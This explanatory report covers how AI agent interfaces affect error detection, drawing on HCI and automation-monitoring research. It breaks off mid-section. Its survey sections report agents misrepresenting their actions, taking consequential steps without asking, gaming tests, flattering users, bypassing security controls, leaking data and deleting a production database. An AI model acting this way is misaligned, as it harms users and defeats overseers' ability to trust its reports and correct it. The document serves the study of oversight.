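# How an AI agent's interface affects which errors occur and which are caught

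## What parts of an agent's interface affect errors, and how is the effect measured?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, files or a command line. People use agents to fix bugs in software, find flights, request quotes or track parcels. Agents make mistakes, and the harm a mistake does depends partly on the interface between the agent and its user. The interface determines what the user can see of the work (visibility), when the agent stops to ask or the user can step in (interruption points), and how long the agent works before handing control back (turn structure).

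Designers of mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the computer can take the lead, argued about these questions in the 1990s, and psychologists have long studied people who monitor automation in cockpits and power stations. AI agents raise the same questions for ordinary users with open-ended tasks. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 documented incidents and concluded that what people could know, see, stop and undo depended on the agent's configuration as well as the model. The same model can fail differently on the same task when it is configured differently.

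### One task and its parts

Suppose a user types a request for a refundable hotel room in Lisbon for two people, from Friday to Sunday, at under 150 euros a night. The agent opens a booking site, enters the dates, sorts the results, looks at a few hotels, picks one, fills in the guest's name and presses the button to confirm the reservation.

An action is any step that reads or changes something outside the conversation. Opening a hotel's page and confirming the reservation are both actions, but only the second can cost money. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that even a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

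A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message from the user and handing back control. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a similar definition to time turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. There, a turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. If the hotel agent pauses to ask whether a shared bathroom is acceptable, the booking takes two turns.

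The trace is the record an interface shows of the agent's steps, stated reasons and screenshots. One product may show every click, while another may show only "Searching hotels". A user of the second product could not tell from the trace that the agent had sorted by price and looked only at the first page.

### How products divide the work

The most cautious interface requires the user to approve every action. In Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt (a request to approve that one action). The user can block a mistake before it has any effect, but has to judge each step separately. Many products ask less often. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's cloud browser should ask for confirmation before a step that may be hard to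 undo or that creates a financial, legal or other commitment. In the Lisbon example, such a rule would produce one prompt, at the reservation button.

With plan approval, the user reviews all the intended steps before the agent carries out any of them. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and explore, but it normally can't make edits until the user accepts the plan, which the user can also rewrite. If the user asked for a refundable room, a plan that reads "sort by price, choose the cheapest room" would show that the agent had forgotten the refund condition. Plan approval would not catch a mistake the agent makes while carrying out a correct plan, such as clicking the wrong rate.

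Other products let the user watch and intervene. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes an agent with its own virtual computer, whose user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. *Introducing Operator* describes an earlier OpenAI agent with a "watch mode" that required close supervision on email and financial pages, and a takeover mode in which the user, not the agent, typed passwords and payment details.

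When an agent works in the background, the user mainly checks its work at the end. GitHub's coding agent, for example, works alone on a separate branch, which is a parallel copy of the code. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says that users can view every step in logs, but they don't have to. *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request* (GitHub, 2025) explains that the agent can put its changes into a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the main version, and that the user's own branch stays unchanged until the user accepts. A programmer who finds a bug in the final review can therefore still fix it before merging, whereas a traveller who reviews a completed booking may find a non-refundable charge.

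Last, a second model can act as an automated reviewer, allowing or blocking actions in the user's place. Anthropic introduced such a reviewer in March 2026 and made it available to all users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In recent versions, most interactive sessions start in this mode by default. Products also combine these arrangements. For example, when Claude Code users approve a plan, they also choose whether to approve each later edit by hand or leave the edits to the automated reviewer.

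Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a broader list of what designers can vary in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*. They reviewed nine agents, interviewed eight practitioners and sorted the design choices into 21 subcategories under four headings: the user's query, the explanation of the agent's activity, the user's control, and the user's mental model of what the agent can do. They then tested the list on 20 employees of a large technology company, who shopped online or booked a holiday rental through an "agent" that was really a researcher in another room. In one of the six tasks, the researcher deliberately got stuck in a navigation loop, and in another, the researcher chose an option the participant had not asked for.

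Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues wanted the agent's actions on screen at all times, but generally agreed that in real life they would not watch in full detail, since watching would save them little time or energy. Many pressed the interrupt button when the agent went wrong in front of them, but one called the button "definitely not enough" for someone not watching the screen. The button is therefore useful only to users who already know the agent has gone wrong. The researchers collected opinions and did not count errors caught, and they decline to say which designs are better.

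### From an error to a correction

That dependency is part of a longer chain. Suppose the agent makes an error by picking a non-refundable rate. Before the user can correct it, the words "non-refundable" must appear somewhere the user could look, which makes the error visible. The user must then notice the words, understand that they contradict the request rather than take them for standard small print, and cancel before the hotel charges the card.

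*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, ties successful error detection to similar conditions: how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. Splitting the process into five links makes it easier to say which link a given interface feature changes.

A hypothetical example shows how losses build up. Suppose that 80% of 100 errors become visible. Users notice 50% of the visible errors, understand 70% of those they notice and, of those they understand, correct 50% in time. The count falls from 100 to 80, then 40, 28 and 14, so 86 errors are not corrected in time, even though no step loses more than half.

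The number of corrected errors depends on the product of these rates, so perfecting a low rate adds more than perfecting a high one. If the other rates stayed the same, making every error visible would raise the number of corrected errors only from 14 to 17.5, while perfect noticing or perfect timing would each raise it to 28. But improving one rate may lower another. If the designer made every error visible by printing every step in a long log, and users then noticed only 35% of the errors instead of 50%, they would correct about 12, fewer than the original 14.

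Prevention reduces the number of errors that occur, so its effect has to be measured separately from that of correction. If a clarifying question at the start cut errors from 100 to 60 and changed nothing else, users would correct about 8 errors instead of 14. Counting only corrections would make the interface look worse, even though the number of uncorrected errors would have fallen from 86 to about 52.

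People can fail to catch an agent's error at different stages. Wang and colleagues recount how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025 and then reported that it had done so. The founder could see and understand the error, but only after the data was gone. Wang and colleagues separated incidents with no timely intervention from those in which an intervention or handoff failed, because the people involved could have done different things in each. People can also fail much earlier, by not noticing the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), programmers readily identified visible failures but often missed silent defects, which leave the result looking correct.

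The understanding link is easy to underrate. Chen and colleagues distinguish where a failure appears from where its cause was introduced. A user who sees an agent delete the wrong folder may blame a careless command and rerun the task with a stricter instruction, when the cause was a permission granted at setup that let the agent reach that folder.

### Measuring detection

To compare interfaces, a researcher needs rates, and the standard ones come from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell a signal from noise from how readily they report one. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) gives the two basic formulas. In the terms of agent oversight they are:

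- detection rate = real errors flagged ÷ all real errors
- false alarm rate = harmless actions flagged ÷ all harmless actions

The base rate is the share of all actions that are errors in the first place.

A detection rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in the overseer's role, illustrates its measures with a 99% detection rate beside a 58% false alarm rate: almost no errors get through, and neither do most of the correct recommendations. Set against this an invented reviewer who detects 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of harmless actions. Signal detection theory scores the ability to tell the two apart as

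d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both reviewers score about 2.12. They are equally good at telling errors from harmless actions, and the first is simply far readier to reject. An interface change that moves a user from one pattern to the other has made the user more suspicious without making the user any more perceptive.

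How often a flag is correct also depends on the base rate of errors. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who flags 80% of errors and 10% of harmless actions would flag 16 errors and 98 harmless actions, so about one flag in seven would be correct. If 200 of the actions were wrong, the same reviewer would flag 160 errors and 80 harmless actions, and two flags in three would be correct. So as agents make fewer errors, a larger proportion of the flags from a reviewer of constant skill will be false alarms.

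*Beyond Accuracy* adds a stricter measure, the "right-reason hit," which corresponds to the understanding link. A hit counts only when the overseer names the requirement that the error violated, because a generally suspicious reviewer will reject some errors by luck.

Companies can count approvals and interruptions much more easily than they can measure these rates, but they can't calculate any of the rates from those counts. If a user approves all 1,000 of an agent's actions, the log looks the same whether the user missed 20 errors or none, because it has no independent record of which actions were wrong.

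In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these differences as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the company also notes other possible explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks, and the default settings push new users towards approvals.

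The number of interruptions is also an imprecise measure of caught errors, because users interrupt for other reasons too. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The fall might mean that the agent made fewer errors, but it could equally mean that people had stopped checking its work.

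The total number of errors is unknown in each case, so the share that was caught can't be calculated. Researchers can get this total by planting errors in an agent's work or by checking every action afterwards. Incident collections can't provide it because they leave out errors that nobody noticed. Wang and colleagues also found that reports rarely recorded whether the agent needed approval or ran in the background consistently enough to compare.

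### What users say goes wrong

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture of the errors themselves, based on users' complaints. The study collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and looked for "delegation failures", cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. The definition covers an agent's conduct, not plain inability such as failing to solve a coding problem. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. A language model then searched all the posts and found 6,623 delegation failures in 4,367 of them.

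| Group in MANDATE | Example | Share of reported instances |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence failure | Ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | Takes a consequential step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norm violation | Agrees with the user against the evidence | 6.8% |
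| Exposure of information | Discloses data to people who should not have it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimization | Passes a test without solving the problem | 1.9% |

The largest category was continuing without making progress, at 15.4%, followed by violating instructions at 13.0% and departing from the expected course of work at 11.5%. False reports of the agent's actions made up 10.3%, which matters for any interface that relies on the agent's final summary. Complaints that an agent had failed to ask before a consequential step (4.2%) were more common than complaints about needless questions (1.2%).

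These are shares of complaints, and people complain about failures that stand out, so Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the categories, said whether the same thing had happened to them, and rated how serious and how noticeable the failure was on five-point scales.

Social failures made up little of the Reddit material but were the most familiar to the people surveyed. Of the 17 asked about an agent that agrees with its user against the evidence, 15 had encountered one, and 13 of 16 had encountered excessive flattery or apology. Eleven of 17 had seen an agent keep running without making progress. Only 5 of 17 had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, and 1 of 14 had experienced an exposure of information. Across the 23 categories, the ranking by Reddit reports had essentially no correlation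 with the ranking by experience (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Unaided recall was no better a guide to experience. When asked at the outset to describe a failure of their own, only 36 of the 73 people gave a specific one, and their answers covered only 14 categories.

Users tended to expect more severe failures to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61). They rated bypassed security controls, consequential steps taken without asking, and false reports of completed work as both severe and hard to notice. If the pattern holds for actual detection, an average detection rate across all errors would make an interface look better than it is, because the missed errors would tend to be the more severe ones.

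The correlation may not be so strong. The ratings record expectations, only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and nobody measured whether these users would have caught the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe and 0.48 points more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible. Most raters of the rare categories hadn't experienced those failures, so differences between the raters could explain some of the correlation. The sample was also narrow, since 45% worked in software engineering and the Reddit communities leaned heavily towards coding. The language model that labelled the posts was usually right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human annotators found.

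In any survey of this kind, people can report only the failures they noticed. Mittal and colleagues found that the categories users rated as easier to notice tended to be the ones more of them had experienced, with a correlation of 0.46. Flattery appears in the agent's reply, while a leak of customer data may not show on the screen at all. Only one person in 14 reported experiencing such a leak, which could mean that leaks are rare or that the other 13 never found out about theirs.

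## When should an assistant act, ask or wait?

Some Reddit users in Mittal and colleagues' study complained that an agent had failed to ask before a consequential step, and others complained that it had asked needlessly. Changing only how often the agent asks tends to reduce one complaint and increase the other, so designers need to know what makes a particular question worth the interruption. Researchers in human-computer interaction worked out an answer in the 1990s, while debating whether software should take the initiative at all.

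### Direct manipulation and interface agents

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents the two sides of a debate held at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect of each action within a tenth of a second and can reverse it. His laboratory's FilmFinder showed about 1,500 films as coloured dots, which users filtered by dragging sliders for length or popularity. He argued that people who can predict a system's behaviour feel in control of it, and will therefore take responsibility for what they do with it.

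Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted software that learned a user's preferences, ran in the background and took the initiative. She argued that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, and that overloaded people have to delegate. Her group's Kasbah agents traded second-hand goods for users, who could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months. Maes was content for users to give up control over details, as car owners do with a mechanic, provided that they never felt out of control.

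An accident during the debates illustrates Shneiderman's worry. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was photographing the event with that camera, and almost all the pictures were unusable because he didn't know that it focused on a narrow area in the centre of the frame. He had no sign of the error while he could still retake them. Shneiderman divided the blame among the photographer, himself for not explaining the camera, and the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

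Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called the approaches complementary, and Shneiderman conceded that adaptive algorithms could be useful underneath a predictable interface, as they are in a car engine. This agreement did not settle when an agent should take the initiative.

### Horvitz's principles and LookOut

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out twelve principles for combining automation with direct manipulation and illustrates them with LookOut, an experimental assistant for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program.

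When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or see the calendar. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment with its best guess at the date and time. The user could then correct the draft and save it.

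The first of Horvitz's principles is that automation must offer real value over doing the job by hand. The other eleven govern six things.

| What the principles govern | What Horvitz recommends | Example from LookOut |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about goals | Estimate what the user wants, weigh the costs and benefits of acting on the estimate, and keep learning | Estimates from the text of an email whether the user wants an appointment |
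| Timing | Take account of the user's attention before acting or interrupting | Waits longer before offering help with a longer message |
| Dialogue | Ask about important doubts, behave courteously and remember recent exchanges | Asks whether to create an appointment |
| Termination | Make the service easy to start and stop | Starts from an icon and disappears if the user says "go away" |
| Cost of wrong guesses | Make mistakes cheap, and do less when less certain | Shows a whole week when it cannot identify the day |
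| Refinement of results | Let the user complete or correct the work | Leaves the appointment open for editing |

Doing less is often a good alternative to asking. If the hotel agent from the Lisbon example can't tell whether a shared bathroom is acceptable, it can shortlist three hotels instead of booking one. The user still gets most of the benefit, and a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds of reading.

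### Deciding between acting and waiting

Horvitz turned the principle of weighing costs and benefits into a rule. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the user wants a certain action. The system can act or wait, and the user either wants the action or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. The expected value of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

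- value of acting = p × (acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (acting when unwanted)
- value of waiting = p × (waiting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (waiting when unwanted)

Call the advantage of acting over waiting when the user wants the action the gain, and the disadvantage when the user doesn't want it the loss. Acting is better when p × gain exceeds (1 − p) × loss. Rearranging gives the threshold above which the system should act:

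p* = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

In an invented example, acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the user wants the action, since the user can still do the job by hand, and 0.9 if not. Acting rather than waiting therefore gains 0.4 if the user wants the action and loses 0.9 if not, so the system should act only if the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.9 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.69. A system that was 60% sure would probably be right to think the user wanted the action, but it should wait, because a wrong action loses more than twice what a right one gains.

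The threshold for acting depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more damage when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. The threshold is lower when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the system fails to help.

### Adding the option to ask

A question usually costs less than an unwanted action, but it is also less useful than simply doing what the user wants. Suppose that asking is worth 0.9 if the user wants the action and 0.8 if not. The three expected values are then:

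- acting: p
- waiting: 0.9 − 0.3p
- asking: 0.8 + 0.1p

The system should wait when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and about 0.89 (0.8 ÷ 0.9), and act when p is higher. Without the option to ask, it would act whenever p was at least 0.69. Asking therefore prevents some unwanted actions when p is between 0.69 and 0.89, and offers help when p is between 0.25 and 0.69, where the system would otherwise do nothing.

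Making actions reversible lowers the upper threshold. If an undo button raises the value of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, the value of acting becomes 0.5 + 0.5p, and acting becomes better than asking at p = 0.75 instead of 0.89. The lower threshold stays at 0.25 because it depends only on the values of waiting and asking.

| Probability that the user wants the action | Wait | Ask | Act without undo | Act with undo |
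|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Horvitz's example of this effect is a larger screen, on which an unwanted calendar window covers less of the user's work. Undo also raises the value of an unwanted action. In the invented example, once that value is above about 0.77, asking is never the best choice. LookOut's unwanted actions did little harm, since the worst it normally did was open a draft that the user had to close. Confirming an unwanted non-refundable room does far more harm, because the user can't get the money back.

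A system that follows the rule will make more errors after it gains an undo button. At p = 0.8 it used to ask, and now it acts, so one in five of those actions is unwanted. The user is still better off on average, as long as the undo is worth what the designer assumed, which depends on the user noticing the unwanted action in time. If users noticed only half of them, the average value of an unwanted action would be 0.25 rather than 0.5, and the system should keep asking until p reaches about 0.85.

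Designers don't have to calculate any of this explicitly. Horvitz notes that they or their users can choose the thresholds directly, and LookOut let users set both. OpenAI's instruction that ChatGPT's cloud browser should ask before steps that may be hard to undo can be read as a rough version of this approach, in which the agent needs more certainty to act when a mistake would do more harm.

### Choosing the moment to interrupt

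The rule can recommend a question without settling how the question should reach a user who is busy with something else. McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguished four methods, using the example of a robotic driver whose human supervisor is talking to a passenger:

- Immediate: the robot breaks into the conversation and insists on an answer.
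- Negotiated: the robot announces that it needs attention, and the supervisor decides when to respond.
- Mediated: a separate program judges when to let the robot through.
- Scheduled: the robot may interrupt only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) gives the full results of an experiment comparing the four methods. Thirty-six people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch figures jumping from a building. Each figure had to bounce three times to be saved. In each four-and-a-half-minute trial, 59 figures jumped and 80 small matching tasks arrived, in which the player had to pair shapes or colours. A matching task hid the game while it was on the screen, but the figures kept falling.

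Players saved the most figures with negotiated interruptions, in which a brief flash announced each matching task and they chose when to switch to it. They also put the matching tasks off and left more of them undone than with immediate interruptions. Players responded fastest to immediate interruptions, but they saved fewer figures and made more wrong matches. Some of the extra wrong matches may have occurred simply because players completed more matches. As a share of matches attempted, only the difference between immediate and scheduled interruptions was statistically significant.

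The scheduled method, which switched tasks every 25 seconds, saved the fewest figures. The mediated method held matching tasks back while many figures were in the air. It was neither the best nor the worst on any of the six measures in the 1999 account, and it saved about as many figures as immediate interruption did. But the mediator only counted figures on the screen, so the result is weak evidence about how a program with better information about the user's activity would perform.

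Some of these differences follow from the set-up, because nobody could respond promptly to a matching task that the scheduled method was still holding back. The two tasks were also independent, and McFarlane accepts that connected tasks might have given different results. An agent's question is usually connected to the agent's work, which may stop until the answer arrives. If the user of the hotel agent finishes writing an email before answering, the email may be better, but someone else may book the room in the meantime.

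Seventeen of the 36 players liked negotiated interruptions best, but each of the other methods was the favourite of at least five people, and a quarter of the players ranked negotiation third or last. People tended to play the game better with the methods they ranked higher, but their ratings of their own skills before the experiment predicted almost nothing. This gives some support to letting users choose how an agent interrupts them, preferably after they have tried the alternatives.

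### From twelve principles to eighteen guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), published two decades after LookOut, condensed 168 recommendations from research, industry and public articles into 18 guidelines. Eight of them correspond to the principles of Horvitz, who co-wrote the paper. Much of the rest concerns what happens before and after an individual decision. Designers should make clear at the start what a system can do and how often it may make mistakes. Later, the system should explain its actions, show how a user's actions will affect its future behaviour, offer settings that apply everywhere, and announce changes to its capabilities.

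The guidelines omit the principle behind the thresholds, which is that a system should weigh benefits, drawbacks and uncertainty. Amershi and colleagues left it out because they wanted guidelines that a designer could check by looking at the interface, and the weighing happens in the underlying model. They do advise that a system clarify the user's goal or do less when in doubt, but they don't specify how much doubt should trigger a question.

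To test the guidelines, 49 practitioners each examined a feature of one of 20 popular products, such as a music recommender or a voice assistant. They found 313 cases of a product following a guideline and 277 of a product breaking one. The guideline on explaining the system's behaviour was among the most frequently broken. Some participants found the guideline on doubt hard to assess, and one said that assessing it would take long use of the product and some knowledge of how it worked internally. Users have the same difficulty. If an interface shows confident actions and guesses in the same way, users have no reason to check the guesses more carefully.

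The study showed that practitioners could recognise the guidelines in a range of products, but it did not measure whether products that followed them caused fewer errors or helped users catch more. Several participants also said that the guideline on timing did not apply to their product because the product acted only when the user asked, which would not be true of most agents.

### Limits of the rule

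The rule can prevent an error only if the system is uncertain about the action. If the hotel agent has misread "free breakfast" as "free cancellation" and estimates a 0.95 probability that the user wants the room, it will book the room without asking. Adjusting the utilities would help only if it raised the threshold above 0.95, and the agent would then also ask about many correct actions.

LookOut also had a much simpler decision to make than an agent does, because it only had to judge whether the user wanted one familiar service. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, describes an agent that has to fix a software bug. It might overlook the need to stay compatible with older versions, or remove an unrelated feature along the way. The user wants the bug fixed, so a high p for "fix the bug" is correct, but it doesn't protect against these side effects.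 Bansal and colleagues argue that users need ways to check both the plan and the agent's understanding of the goal, so that misunderstandings come to light before an irrevocable action.

Another difficulty is that the rule treats each decision separately. Suppose a task takes 20 actions, each with an independent 95% chance of being what the user wants. Every action clears the 0.89 threshold, so the agent never asks, yet the chance that all 20 are wanted is only about 36%. This would be acceptable if each mistake did a small, separate harm. But if the agent enters the wrong dates at the start, the rest of the work is wasted, so the value of asking depends on how much later work relies on the answer.

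The utilities are hard to obtain, and modest changes in them shift the threshold for acting. In the example above, asking about a wanted action was worth 0.9. Lowering that value to 0.85 would put the threshold at 0.84, and raising it to 0.95 would put it at 0.94. Horvitz gave LookOut default utilities that users could change, and studied how long people read a message before turning to the calendar. He reports no test of whether the thresholds helped users.

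Researchers have since measured one of the rule's inputs, the cost of an interruption. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid a phone call or an on-screen alert in different situations. Participants also watched recordings of themselves at work and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. The researchers then trained a model to predict those levels from computer activity, calendars, sound and video.

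For two participants with five hours of recordings each, the model chose the right level 73% and 64% of the time, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common level. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and tested the model on a random 15% of them, so most test slices probably had near-identical neighbours in the training data. When each person's model was tested on the other person, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than the simple guess. A model trained on three people together did better, at 55% and 66%, but it was tested on people whose data it had trained on, so the result doesn't show how well it would work for someone new.

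Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, used a more objective measure, the time people took to resume their task after an interruption. Either measure helps to estimate how much a question disrupts the user, but not the value of the action, such as how much worse an unwanted hotel booking is than no booking.

Finally, the rule assumes that the user will answer carefully. In the example, asking about an unwanted action is worth 0.8 because the user says no. If the user approves it by reflex, the action goes ahead and the value is 0. If the user approves half of the unwanted actions by reflex, the average value of asking about one falls to 0.4, and asking is the best choice only when p is between about 0.63 and 0.80, instead of between 0.25 and 0.89. If the user approves more than about 72% of them by reflex, asking is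 never the best choice, and the system would do better to act or wait based on its own estimate.

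## What happens to people who monitor automated systems?

Some users approve an agent's requests by reflex. Psychologists found similar lapses in pilots and plant operators, who were trained and whose job was to pay attention. They traced many of these lapses to the way engineers had divided the work between person and machine, so users who approve by reflex aren't necessarily lazy.

### Bainbridge's ironies

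*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work more difficult. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching for problems and taking over when they occur.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. When experienced plant operators change a setting by hand, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have slipped back towards the beginner's level, but has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Understanding of the process fades too, because people build it by acting on the process and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of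 the time relied on operators who had first learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Those who controlled plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over within seconds has to make decisions with very little information. A programmer who returns to a coding agent after an hour in meetings has a milder version of this problem. The agent may ask a question that makes sense only to someone who has followed the last 50 steps.

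A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow every calculation as it happens, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check the details, the computer should work at a speed and by methods they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

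Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A coding agent can similarly hide a fault by working around a broken component without telling the user, so the program seems to run normally.

To preserve operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the largest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job. *Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies rather than an experiment of its own. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and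 more reliable.

### Stages and levels of automation

An agent can take over some parts of a task and leave others to the user. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a model that describes automation by its type and its level. *What to Automate* (2014) summarises the type as the part of human information processing that the automation supports, and the level as the division of control between person and machine. The model has four types, usually called stages because they follow one another. The Lisbon hotel booking illustrates them:

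| Stage | Lower level of automation | Higher level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Opens the hotel pages that the user names | Decides which sites and hotels to look at |
| Analysing information | Lists the prices in a table | Works out which rates are refundable and ranks the hotels |
| Choosing an action | Suggests three hotels | Selects one hotel |
| Carrying out the action | Fills in the form and leaves the button to the user | Confirms the reservation and reports it afterwards |

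Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used a ten-level scale for the automation of decisions. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it acts and ignores the person. A permission prompt falls in the middle, at the level where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.

An agent can work at a high level of automation in the early stages of a task and a low level in the last. For example, it may ask the user to approve a hotel reservation. The user then controls the booking, but the agent may already have skipped the only suitable hotel while gathering information, and the user would not be able to tell from the prompt.

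### Complacency and declining vigilance

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

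After about 20 minutes of monitoring an automated system while doing other work, people were substantially worse at catching its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently in both cases.

Most people who delegate a task to an agent want to do something else in the meantime, so they resemble the participants who had several tasks more than those who only monitored. The finding on variable reliability is harder to apply to agents. They do well on some tasks and badly on others, which might keep users alert, but only if users notice the difference.

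A decline in vigilance is a loss of attention over time that can occur even when people have nothing else to do. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 research, wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Researchers have since observed the decline in people monitoring computer networks for intrusions, semi-automated trains and industrial processes. Asking people to keep records doesn't necessarily help, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as Bainbridge noted. Users might likewise approve a long series of permission prompts without taking in their contents.

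Complacency also differs from automation bias, although both leave errors uncorrected. Automation complacency means checking a system less when it has usually been right. Automation bias means tending to accept a system's suggestion over other evidence, or in place of one's own judgement. If the hotel agent wrongly says a room is refundable, a complacent user never opens the booking page, while a user with automation bias opens it, sees "non-refundable", and decides that the agent must have had a reason.

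The two problems need different interface changes. An alert that brings the booking page to the front might help the complacent user, but the biased user has already seen the page. That user might do better if the interface asked which rate they wanted before showing the agent's choice.

### Loss of awareness and slow recovery

A person who notices that automation has failed must then decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this using a navigation task in which people worked with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the system failed, people took longer to decide if they had poorer situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening and what it meant.

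How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out the situation to passively receiving the system's answers. If so, showing users more information would not fully restore their awareness, because they still would not be working out the answers themselves.

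*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a control task that changed as they worked, and compared several ways of dividing the task between person and computer. People recovered less well from automation failures when they had no part in carrying out the actions, which is the stage that agents most visibly take over. A user who chose every hotel but never used the booking site might struggle to find the cancellation page when the agent got stuck.

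### Pilots who had to consent to each action

One way to keep people involved is to require their agreement before the automation acts. Aviation researchers call this management by consent, and a permission prompt works the same way. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested it with 30 pilots of the Boeing 757, an airliner with a highly automated cockpit.

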